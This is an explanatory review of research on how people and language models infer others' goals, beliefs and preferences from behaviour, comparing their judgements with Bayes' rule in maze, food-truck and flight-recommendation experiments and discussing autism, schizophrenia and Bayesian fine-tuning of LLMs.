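In the 2017 study, Chambon and colleagues scanned people's brains while they watched the films. To estimate what each person expected at any moment, the researchers kept a running count of past intentions, giving less weight to older films. They then predicted each person's correct answers from this expectation, the length of the film, and an interaction between the two.

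This analysis resembles Grether's regression but uses the length of the film instead of a likelihood ratio. A coefficient of 1 therefore has no special meaning, and the analysis can show that one person relied on expectation more than another, but not which of them was closer to Bayes' rule.

Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, varied with the combination of expectation and evidence in all the tasks. The more strongly expectation and evidence interacted in a person's answers, the more strongly they tended to interact in this region's activity, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.63. When the intention was more abstract, the region's activity was more closely linked to that of the right temporoparietal junction, an area above the ear involved in thinking about other minds. Chambon and colleagues compared models of this link, and in the best one the abstractness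 of the intention changed the frontal region's influence on the junction, rather than the junction's influence on the frontal region.

With 18 people, correlations of this size are imprecise. The results are evidence about where the brain may combine the two sources, but not about how accurately it does so.

### Aliens in a maze

The maze experiments that Baker and colleagues published in 2009 measured degrees of belief rather than single choices. Participants watched a dot, described as an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three marked places. The researchers rescaled the ratings to add up to one and compared them with four models:

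- The fixed-goal model assumes that the alien pursues one place throughout.
- The changing-goal model allows the alien to switch after any step.
- The subgoal model allows it to pass through another place on the way.
- The last-move rule looks only at the direction of the most recent step.

Sixteen people took part in the first experiment and gave their ratings as each path unfolded. Another sixteen saw a longer path and judged what the alien had been aiming for at an earlier point. In the third experiment, 23 people saw complete paths and predicted which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting point. The table shows the correlation between each model and people's average judgements, on animations that the researchers had not used to fit the model's settings:

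| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last-move rule | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last-move rule did nearly as well as the best model in the first two experiments because most paths led fairly directly to one place, so the latest step usually pointed to the same goal as the whole path. The clearest evidence that people use earlier steps comes from mazes where a wall had a gap. An alien that walked around the wall had passed up a shortcut to place B. A few steps later, when its latest moves fitted places A and B equally well, people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the last-move rule gave them about equal probability. If the alien then turned clearly toward B, people changed their minds at once, but the fixed-goal model still gave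 A the higher probability.

No single model matched people's judgements best in every experiment. In each experiment, however, the model that best matched their judgements also best explained the aliens' movements across the whole set of animations. This suggests that people adapt the kinds of goal they consider to the behaviour they have been seeing, as an observer with a hierarchical prior would.

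### What the fitted β can hide

The best value of β for the changing-goal model was 2.0 when people judged the current goal and 0.5 when they judged an earlier one. At 2.0, a step worth one unit more under one goal than under another multiplies the odds of the first goal over the second by 7.4. At 0.5, it multiplies them by 1.6, so the same step is much weaker evidence for that goal.

Baker and colleagues offer two explanations. People in the second experiment were told that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go, so they may have expected more erratic behaviour. Alternatively, the task may have been harder and left people less sure of their answers. The first explanation corresponds to a low β and the second is closer to a low b. The ratings fit either explanation, and the researchers did not ask people how reliably they thought an alien would head for a known goal.

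The experiments provide even less evidence about a. The cover story gave no reason to think that aliens went to A more often than to B or C. With equal priors, the log prior odds are zero, so the value of a has no effect. An observer who ignores prior knowledge would give the same ratings as one who weighs it perfectly. The experiments test other assumptions about goals, such as how often they change, but not how people use the knowledge that one goal is more common than another.

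A person's answers can also correlate highly with the correct ones when the weights are wrong. Suppose Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% in five cases, and a person halves both weights, a and b. The person will answer 25%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 75%. These answers are much too cautious, but their correlation with the correct ones is 0.998.

### The food trucks

The 2017 study by Baker and colleagues tested how people infer beliefs as well as desires. In the first experiment, a student looks for lunch on a campus served by Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks. There are only two parking places for the trucks, and a building hides one of them. Sixteen people watched 73 animations of the student's route and rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had believed at first about the hidden place. If the student passed the Korean truck, saw the Lebanese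 one behind the building and turned back, people judged that the student liked Mexican food best and had hoped to find that truck behind the building.

In the second experiment, 176 people saw only the route and had to work out where three food carts were. They knew which carts the person preferred and that the first two choices might be closed. The full model was compared with three simpler ones: one in which the agent always knows what is where, one in which walking costs nothing, and a set of cues based on the direction of movement. These are the correlations with people's judgements:

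| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Positions of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The two models that simplified the agent failed almost completely to predict beliefs, and they predicted desires less well than the full model. This supports the idea that people infer beliefs and desires together. The movement cues predicted beliefs about as well as the full model, but they needed ten fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second.

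The 73 animations fall into only seven types, according to which trucks were present and whether the student went to look. When Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions barely correlated with people's ratings of desires (0.07) and correlated modestly with their ratings of beliefs (0.28). They had also excluded five animations in which the student's route did not make sense for a rational agent, so the results do not show how people interpret behaviour that looks irrational.

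The prior is again the main limitation here. The model started with roughly equal probabilities for different tastes and beliefs in the first experiment, and with equal probabilities for every arrangement of the carts in the second. Baker and colleagues also chose β to fit people's ratings, setting it to 2.5 in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second. If people had given behaviour half its proper weight, a lower β would have removed most of the mismatch between the model and their ratings. The good fit therefore strongly supports the idea that people interpret a route by asking what a sensible agent would do, but it is weak evidence that they weigh the route correctly against what they already knew.

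To test how people weigh expectation against observation, an experiment would have to give them a prior and vary its strength. It might tell some participants that half the students in a department prefer Korean food and others that nine in ten do, then show everyone the same route. It would also have to ask participants how reliably a student walks to a favourite truck. Newer work has mostly kept the earlier design. In 2025, Ying and colleagues again gave every possible goal the same prior when they compared their method with people's judgements.

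### Autism

Some of the difficulties that autistic people have in understanding others might come from unusual weighting of expectation and observation. *Prior Knowledge, Episodic Control and Theory of Mind in Autism* (Zalla and Korman, 2018) reviews two versions of this idea: prior expectations have too little influence (a low a), or the senses have too much (a high b). Both predict that an autistic observer will rely more on what they see, so they are hard to distinguish in an experiment that records only choices.

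One study in the review used films like those of Chambon and colleagues. Expectations influenced the comparison group's judgements more when the intention was social, but influenced the autistic group's judgements about as much whether or not the intention was social. Autistic participants interpreted the movements themselves normally. They had no initial preference for tit-for-tat, but learned to expect it as the experiment went on. This pattern fits a difference in what people assume about social exchanges better than a general inability to use priors.

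A second study suggests the opposite. Autistic participants and a comparison group played a game in which they could entrust money to four partners over many rounds. Short biographies described two partners as having done something admirable and two as having done something blameworthy. One partner of each kind then behaved in a way that contradicted the biography. At first, both groups trusted the admirable partners more. By the end, the comparison group relied mainly on how each partner had played, while the biographies still strongly influenced the autistic participants, who never fully trusted the cooperative partner with a bad reputation.

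A low value of a cannot explain both results. Zalla and Korman suggest that autistic people have difficulty combining prior knowledge flexibly with new feedback, whichever has more influence at the time. But the trust game result has other possible explanations. Participants may have learned too little from the partners' moves (a low b rather than a high a), or they may have expected a partner to return the money but not wanted to reward someone who had behaved badly. The game recorded what people did with their money, which depends on their values as well as their beliefs.

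A prior can also have no influence because it does not come to mind. In one story used to test theory of mind, a friend tells a woman who has just moved into a flat that the curtains are awful and she should get new ones. To see this as an innocent mistake, a reader has to work out that the friend has not visited before and thinks the curtains came with the flat. Zalla and Korman report that autistic adults seemed to do better than in earlier studies when the stories stated such background facts. They call the finding preliminary, and it rests on a comparison with other experiments rather than with a control group. If it holds, part of the difficulty is retrieving relevant knowledge, and a regression that assumes the person has the prior in mind would give a misleadingly low estimate of a.

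### Schizophrenia

Some people with schizophrenia hold false beliefs about what others intend, for example that a neighbour means them harm. In a 2011 patient study, *Mentalizing under influence*, Chambon and colleagues reported that patients depended abnormally on prior expectations. In their 2017 paper, they propose that delusions form and persist when behaviour contradicts an expectation and the brain fails to correct it. They expect the problem to be worse for abstract intentions, because a single action seldom rules one out.

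The imaging results do not test this proposal, since none of the 18 participants had a psychiatric history. A belief that survives contrary evidence also does not show which part of the inference is unusual. The person may give the prior too much weight or the behaviour too little, or they may weigh both correctly but hold unusual beliefs about how a hostile person acts. Someone who thinks a hostile neighbour would pretend to be friendly will treat a friendly greeting as equally likely from a friend or an enemy. The greeting's likelihood ratio is then 1, so even an observer with a = b = 1 would have no reason to change their mind. Asking patients how they expect hostile and friendly neighbours to behave would help separate these explanations.

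## Whether language models update correctly on behaviour

Researchers can judge an observer's reasoning more easily when they set the agent's preferences and choice rule themselves, because they can then calculate the correct posterior. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) built such a test, in which a language model acts as a flight booking assistant and has to infer a simulated user's preferences from the flights the user chooses.

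### The flight recommendation task

Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, all on a scale from 0 to 1. A user gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and always chooses the flight with the highest weighted sum. Qiu and colleagues used 624 of the 625 possible combinations of weights, leaving out the one in which every weight is 0.

In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, recommends one, and learns which one the user chose. After each round, the researchers test it on 100 new sets of three flights without telling it the answers. Guessing would score 33%.

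For comparison, they wrote a Bayesian assistant that starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have chosen differently, as the softmax rule does when β is infinitely high. It then recommends the flight that is best under the average weights of the remaining users.

A smaller version with only price and duration has 24 possible users, 10 of whom (42%) prefer cheap flights. Suppose the user chooses a flight that is 0.3 cheaper and 0.2 longer than the only alternative. Twelve of the possible users would have made that choice, and nine of them prefer cheap flights, so the probability that the user prefers cheap flights rises to 75%. The other three like long flights, and one of these also likes expensive flights, though less strongly.

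The table shows how often each observer recommended the right flight:

| Observer | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

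Five of the eight models gained three points or less from four more rounds, while the Bayesian assistant gained 23. The human scores come from 720 people, each of whom advised one of 48 simulated users. These people improved more than any model except the larger Llama, but fell far short of the Bayesian assistant.

Qiu and colleagues tried asking Gemma 2 9B to reason step by step, giving it the features as plain numbers, and extending the task to 30 rounds. Its accuracy stayed between 36% and 39%.

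Some of the models' errors come from making poor use of what they infer. When Qiu and colleagues asked Gemma to rate the user's taste for each feature and applied the Bayesian assistant's decision rule to the ratings, accuracy rose to 48%. When they instead described the Bayesian assistant's posterior to Gemma in words, its recommendations were right only 38% of the time. Similarly, in the survey data, in-context learning never significantly beat an explicit choice model.

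In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with film ratings. The models saw up to 50 ratings from one of four types of viewer, then had to identify the type and predict the viewer's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably improve their predictions.

### Falling back on stored assumptions

van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, describe the untrained models as often relying on simple rules, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. This rule works badly here because 250 of the simulated users prefer cheap flights, 250 prefer expensive ones and 124 don't care about price.

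The models gave different answers when asked about the preferences of a user they had not yet observed. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers favoured cheap, short and early flights. Gemma 2 9B's mostly indicated no preference, apart from a moderate one for fewer stops, although it may not use these stated assumptions when it recommends flights. Gemma was less accurate for users whose preferences were further from its stated prior, but the Bayesian assistant was not.

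People sometimes make the same assumption about price. In one example, a user who cared mainly about leaving early had twice chosen a flight that happened to be the cheapest. In the next round, 60% of participants recommended the cheapest flight, but the user chose the earliest. The participants' guess fitted the evidence so far and would be sensible for a real traveller.

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as users, who stated their preferences and then chose flights in five rounds. The untrained models did well with these users from the start but didn't improve as they saw more choices. To check whether stored knowledge explained the good start, the researchers looked at only the simulated users whose preferences matched those the participants had stated. Gemma's accuracy was about 60% for this group, compared with 37% for all 624 simulated users.

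Gemma's prior is therefore useful for real travellers, and its main weakness is updating. A strong prior alone is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement, because the simulated users never make mistakes and a single choice can rule out a preference. Gemma might have treated users' choices as erratic, which would justify learning slowly, but 30 rounds should still have made some difference.

### Training on the assistant's guesses

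Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models on 6,240 recorded conversations, ten for each simulated user. In oracle teaching, the assistant always recommends the flight the user will choose. In Bayesian teaching, it makes the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, which are often wrong in the early rounds.

The table shows accuracy on flights and on two tasks that the models had not trained on:

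| Model | Training | Flights, one round | Flights, five rounds | Hotels, five rounds | Web shopping, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37% | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Right answers | 50% | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Bayesian guesses | 57% | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 36% | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | Right answers | 48% | 62% | 56% | 63% |
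| Llama 3 8B | Bayesian guesses | 57% | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37% | 37% | 36% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right answers | 43% | 53% | 48% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Bayesian guesses | 55% | 68% | 59% | 69% |

Training a model on the Bayesian assistant's guesses teaches it better than training it on the right answers. This may seem odd, because in principle the two methods should lead to much the same behaviour. A model that learns to predict the right answers as well as possible would learn how likely the user is to choose each flight, given the earlier choices, and the Bayesian assistant usually recommends the most likely one.

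However, the right answers are a noisier training signal. After one round, the assistant's best guess is right 58% of the time, so in the other 42% of cases, oracle teaching trains the model to recommend a flight that the evidence did not favour. The model has to average over many examples to find the pattern, whereas Bayesian teaching always shows the recommendation that follows from the evidence. Noise may not be the whole explanation, since adding more examples brought no significant improvement.

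Qiu and colleagues tested two other explanations with Gemma. One was that wrong answers prevent the model from memorising its training data. When they replaced 40% of the right answers with random wrong ones, roughly matching the Bayesian assistant's error rate, Gemma's accuracy after five rounds was only 45%. The Bayesian assistant's mistakes are useful because they are reasonable given the evidence.

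The other explanation was that the assistant passes on the correct prior, since the assistant's uniform prior matches how the researchers created the users. To test this, they trained Gemma on assistants with different priors. Gemma scored 76% when the assistant had the uniform prior, 71% when it had Gemma's own stated prior, and 66% when it had the opposite of that prior. The prior made some difference, but even the lowest score was far above untrained Gemma's.

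Training on explicit beliefs had a narrower effect. When the researchers trained Gemma to state the assistant's most probable set of weights but not to recommend flights, recommendations calculated from its stated beliefs were right 79% of the time, while the recommendations it made directly were right 55% of the time. Training on both raised the accuracy of its direct recommendations to 78%.

### How far the skill carries over

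The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, but its four features are distance, price, rating and amenities. The trained models improved on the hotel task but remained well below the Bayesian assistant's 81%.

Web shopping is a harder test because it uses descriptions of real products, and each user has a goal such as a machine-washable shirt in size XL. Bayesian teaching on flights raised shopping accuracy by 11 to 26 points, while models trained directly on shopping data reached final scores of 81% to 84%. Qwen did better with Bayesian teaching than with oracle teaching, but the difference was not statistically significant. The task still has the same format as the training conversations, in which the model recommends an option each round and the user responds.

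In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a Bayesian program that also chooses which questions to ask, and found little transfer when the format changed. In one task, the model asks a user to compare pairs of films and then recommends another film. In the others, it works out hidden logic circuits or guesses a secret word.

Training helped greatly on the task it covered. The recommended film's average position improved from 0.50 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 is the user's favourite among the films available and 0.5 is about what guessing would give. The training included the program's estimates of the user's tastes, which the model learned to write out before each action. Models trained only on the program's actions gathered much of the information they needed but often failed to turn it into a good recommendation. When Li and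 colleagues left one task out of training, the model showed little of the skill on that task.

### Inside the trained models

A model can make the same recommendations as the Bayesian assistant without reasoning in the same way. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examined the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained. They set four increasingly demanding requirements for calling a model Bayesian. These are their main results for Gemma 2 9B:

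| Requirement | Measure | Trained on Bayesian guesses | Trained on right answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It acts like the assistant | Same recommendation in round five | 84% | 69% | 33% for guessing |
| It represents the same beliefs | Distance of its decoded prior from the assistant's | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.62 to 0.77 for a flat prior |
| It acts on those beliefs | Correct response to an injected belief | 77% | 52% | 50% for never changing its answer |
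| It chooses as its beliefs imply | Accuracy gained if the assistant's formula makes the choice | 2 points | 9 points | 0 if it already uses them fully |

If a user's preferences are fixed, the order of their choices should not affect what a model infers about those preferences. When Tsvilodub and colleagues shuffled the first four rounds, neither trained model's agreement with the assistant changed significantly. Replacing one of the user's choices with a random one also made no significant difference, but replacing three lowered agreement for both models.

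The Bayesian-taught model's errors were also closer to Bayes' rule. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the assistant's last choice 17%. The figures for the model trained on right answers were 48% and 26%.

The researchers looked for beliefs inside the models by training linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a quantity from a model's internal activity. They used the probes to read out the prior before the fifth choice and the posterior after it, then measured each one's distance from the assistant's (zero is a perfect match). Both became readable in roughly the 15th to 25th of Gemma's 42 layers. The posterior was slightly harder to read than the prior, with a distance of 0.35 in the Bayesian-taught model and 0.45 in the other. The probes recovered little from untrained Gemma.

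A probe may find information that the model never uses, so the researchers tested whether the model acts on its beliefs by giving it one of their choosing, such as that the user strongly prefers long flights. They averaged the model's internal activity over the 500 conversations in which the assistant held that belief most strongly, then blended the average into the model's activity during a new conversation. The model should change its recommendation only when the new belief would change the assistant's.

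The Bayesian-taught model responded correctly 77% of the time, with equal weight given to cases where it should change and cases where it should not. Injecting random activity of the same strength hardly affected its answers. The non-random injection worked only when it covered several layers and many words, and it stopped working in the upper layers, even though probes could still detect the belief there.

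The model trained on right answers scored close to 50%, so it seems to encode beliefs that barely affect its answers. Its score rose from 52% to 61% when the researchers injected beliefs from the Bayesian-taught model instead of its own. This is still far below the Bayesian-taught model's 77%, so better beliefs explain only part of the difference between the two models.

The last requirement is that a model choose as its beliefs imply. To test this, the researchers put the decoded beliefs into the Bayesian assistant's decision formula. For the Bayesian-taught Gemma, this raised agreement with the assistant only from 84% to 86%, so the model already made nearly full use of its decoded beliefs. Llama's gain was similar, at three points, but Qwen's was seven. Injecting beliefs also affected Llama less than Gemma, and Qwen hardly at all. The conclusion in the paper's title therefore fits Gemma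 better than Qwen.

### What is still not Bayesian

Even the Bayesian-taught Gemma has less accurate beliefs than the assistant. It is also more decisive, giving its chosen flight an average probability of 74%, compared with 46% for a softmax version of the assistant with β = 1. Gemma's probabilities matched the assistant's best at β = 4. When users chose at random in some rounds, the beliefs decoded from Gemma were also too confident, although this may be because the probes were trained only on consistent users.

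Gemma also doesn't seem to keep a running posterior and update it after each round. Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked parts of the conversation from influencing later parts. When each recommendation could draw directly on only the latest feedback, so that earlier evidence could reach it only through a running posterior, agreement fell from 84% to 56%. When the final recommendation could draw directly on every earlier round, but no information could pass between rounds, it fell only to 68%. The model therefore seems to rely more on combining all the evidence at the end. Both methods are valid ways to apply Bayes' rule, but both restrictions reduced agreement, so neither method fully describes what the model does.

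### Tests on newer models

Gemma 2, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were released in 2024, and GPT-4.1 Mini in 2025. None was trained to reason at length before answering, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Newer models have been tested on different tasks, so their scores can't be compared directly with the flight scores.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, found that extended reasoning helps language models combine evidence. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then guesses which one is biased. When GPT-5 played 15 rounds without extended reasoning, the evidence it had collected gave the button it chose a 52% probability, on average, of being the biased one. With extended reasoning, the average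 rose to 80%.

Across the eight models tested with and without reasoning, reasoning reduced the loss in success from combining evidence badly by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the loss from choosing the wrong buttons by only 3.0 points. Several models combined the evidence as well as people did, or better. The failure of a step-by-step prompt to help Gemma 2 9B is therefore a poor guide to what models trained to reason can do. But the button game doesn't involve preferences or much stored knowledge, and its rules give the exact likelihoods.

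Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *JARVIS-Bench*, collected daily logs from 42 people over four to six weeks and added synthetic events consistent with their habits. They then asked 54 language models, including some from 2026, to predict each person's answers to 100 four-option multiple-choice questions about their preferences.

With no information about the person, the models averaged 34.8%, about ten points above guessing, so general knowledge of people helped somewhat. The full log raised the average to 47.2%, and a written profile added another 3.5 points. The best score from the log alone was 55.0%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score overall, 73.2%, when given the log, the profile and a deliberately vague summary of the person's survey answers.

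These scores show that behaviour helps current models infer preferences, but not whether the models update correctly. Four weeks of meals and errands may not contain the answer to every question. No Bayesian assistant exists for this task to show how much a perfect observer could infer, so a score of 55% might be close to the best possible or far below it.

### What known preferences and a uniform prior leave out

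The flight task has an exact answer because the researchers simplified the user, for example by simulating users who never make mistakes. Qiu and colleagues found that real participants chose the flight that best fitted their stated preferences only 60% of the time, and about 60% of participants departed from those preferences at least twice in five rounds.

A single such choice makes the Bayesian assistant permanently rule out the person's stated preferences. The models it taught did better than it did with these users. The assistant's calculation is exact only for agents that never make mistakes, so a softmax likelihood with a finite β would have been a fairer standard for real people.

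Because its priors are equal, the task also cannot measure whether the observer gives prior knowledge its proper weight. The maze experiments of Baker and colleagues have the same limit. The instructions don't tell the model that expensive tastes are as common as cheap ones. A model that expects travellers to want cheap flights loses accuracy, even though its belief is true of most real travellers.

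Training on uniform users may even remove useful knowledge. Qiu and colleagues tested the models on choices that perfectly matched real people's stated preferences. Untrained Gemma was the most accurate at first, probably because of its prior, but got worse as it saw more choices. The Bayesian-taught version was less accurate at first but the most accurate by the end. An assistant with a realistic prior might teach a model both to use prior knowledge and to revise it. The researchers tried an assistant that started from Gemma's own prior, but they scored the resulting model on the uniform users, which puts a realistic prior at a disadvantage.

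The user's preferences also stay the same throughout the flight task, and the model doesn't have to work out whether they do. In *HorizonBench* (2026), where some preferences change over a long history, all 25 models did worse on the changed preferences than on the stable ones, by 2.7 points on average. The flight task also supplies the four features that matter, so the model doesn't have to come up with possible goals, and no user chooses by a feature outside the four, such as airline. The user sees every flight on offer, so the model doesn't have to consider false beliefs either.

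The experiment suggested for people, which varies a stated prior while keeping the behaviour the same, would also work on language models. Researchers could tell the model what share of customers prefer cheap flights and how often customers choose carelessly, then ask it for probabilities instead of a single recommendation.
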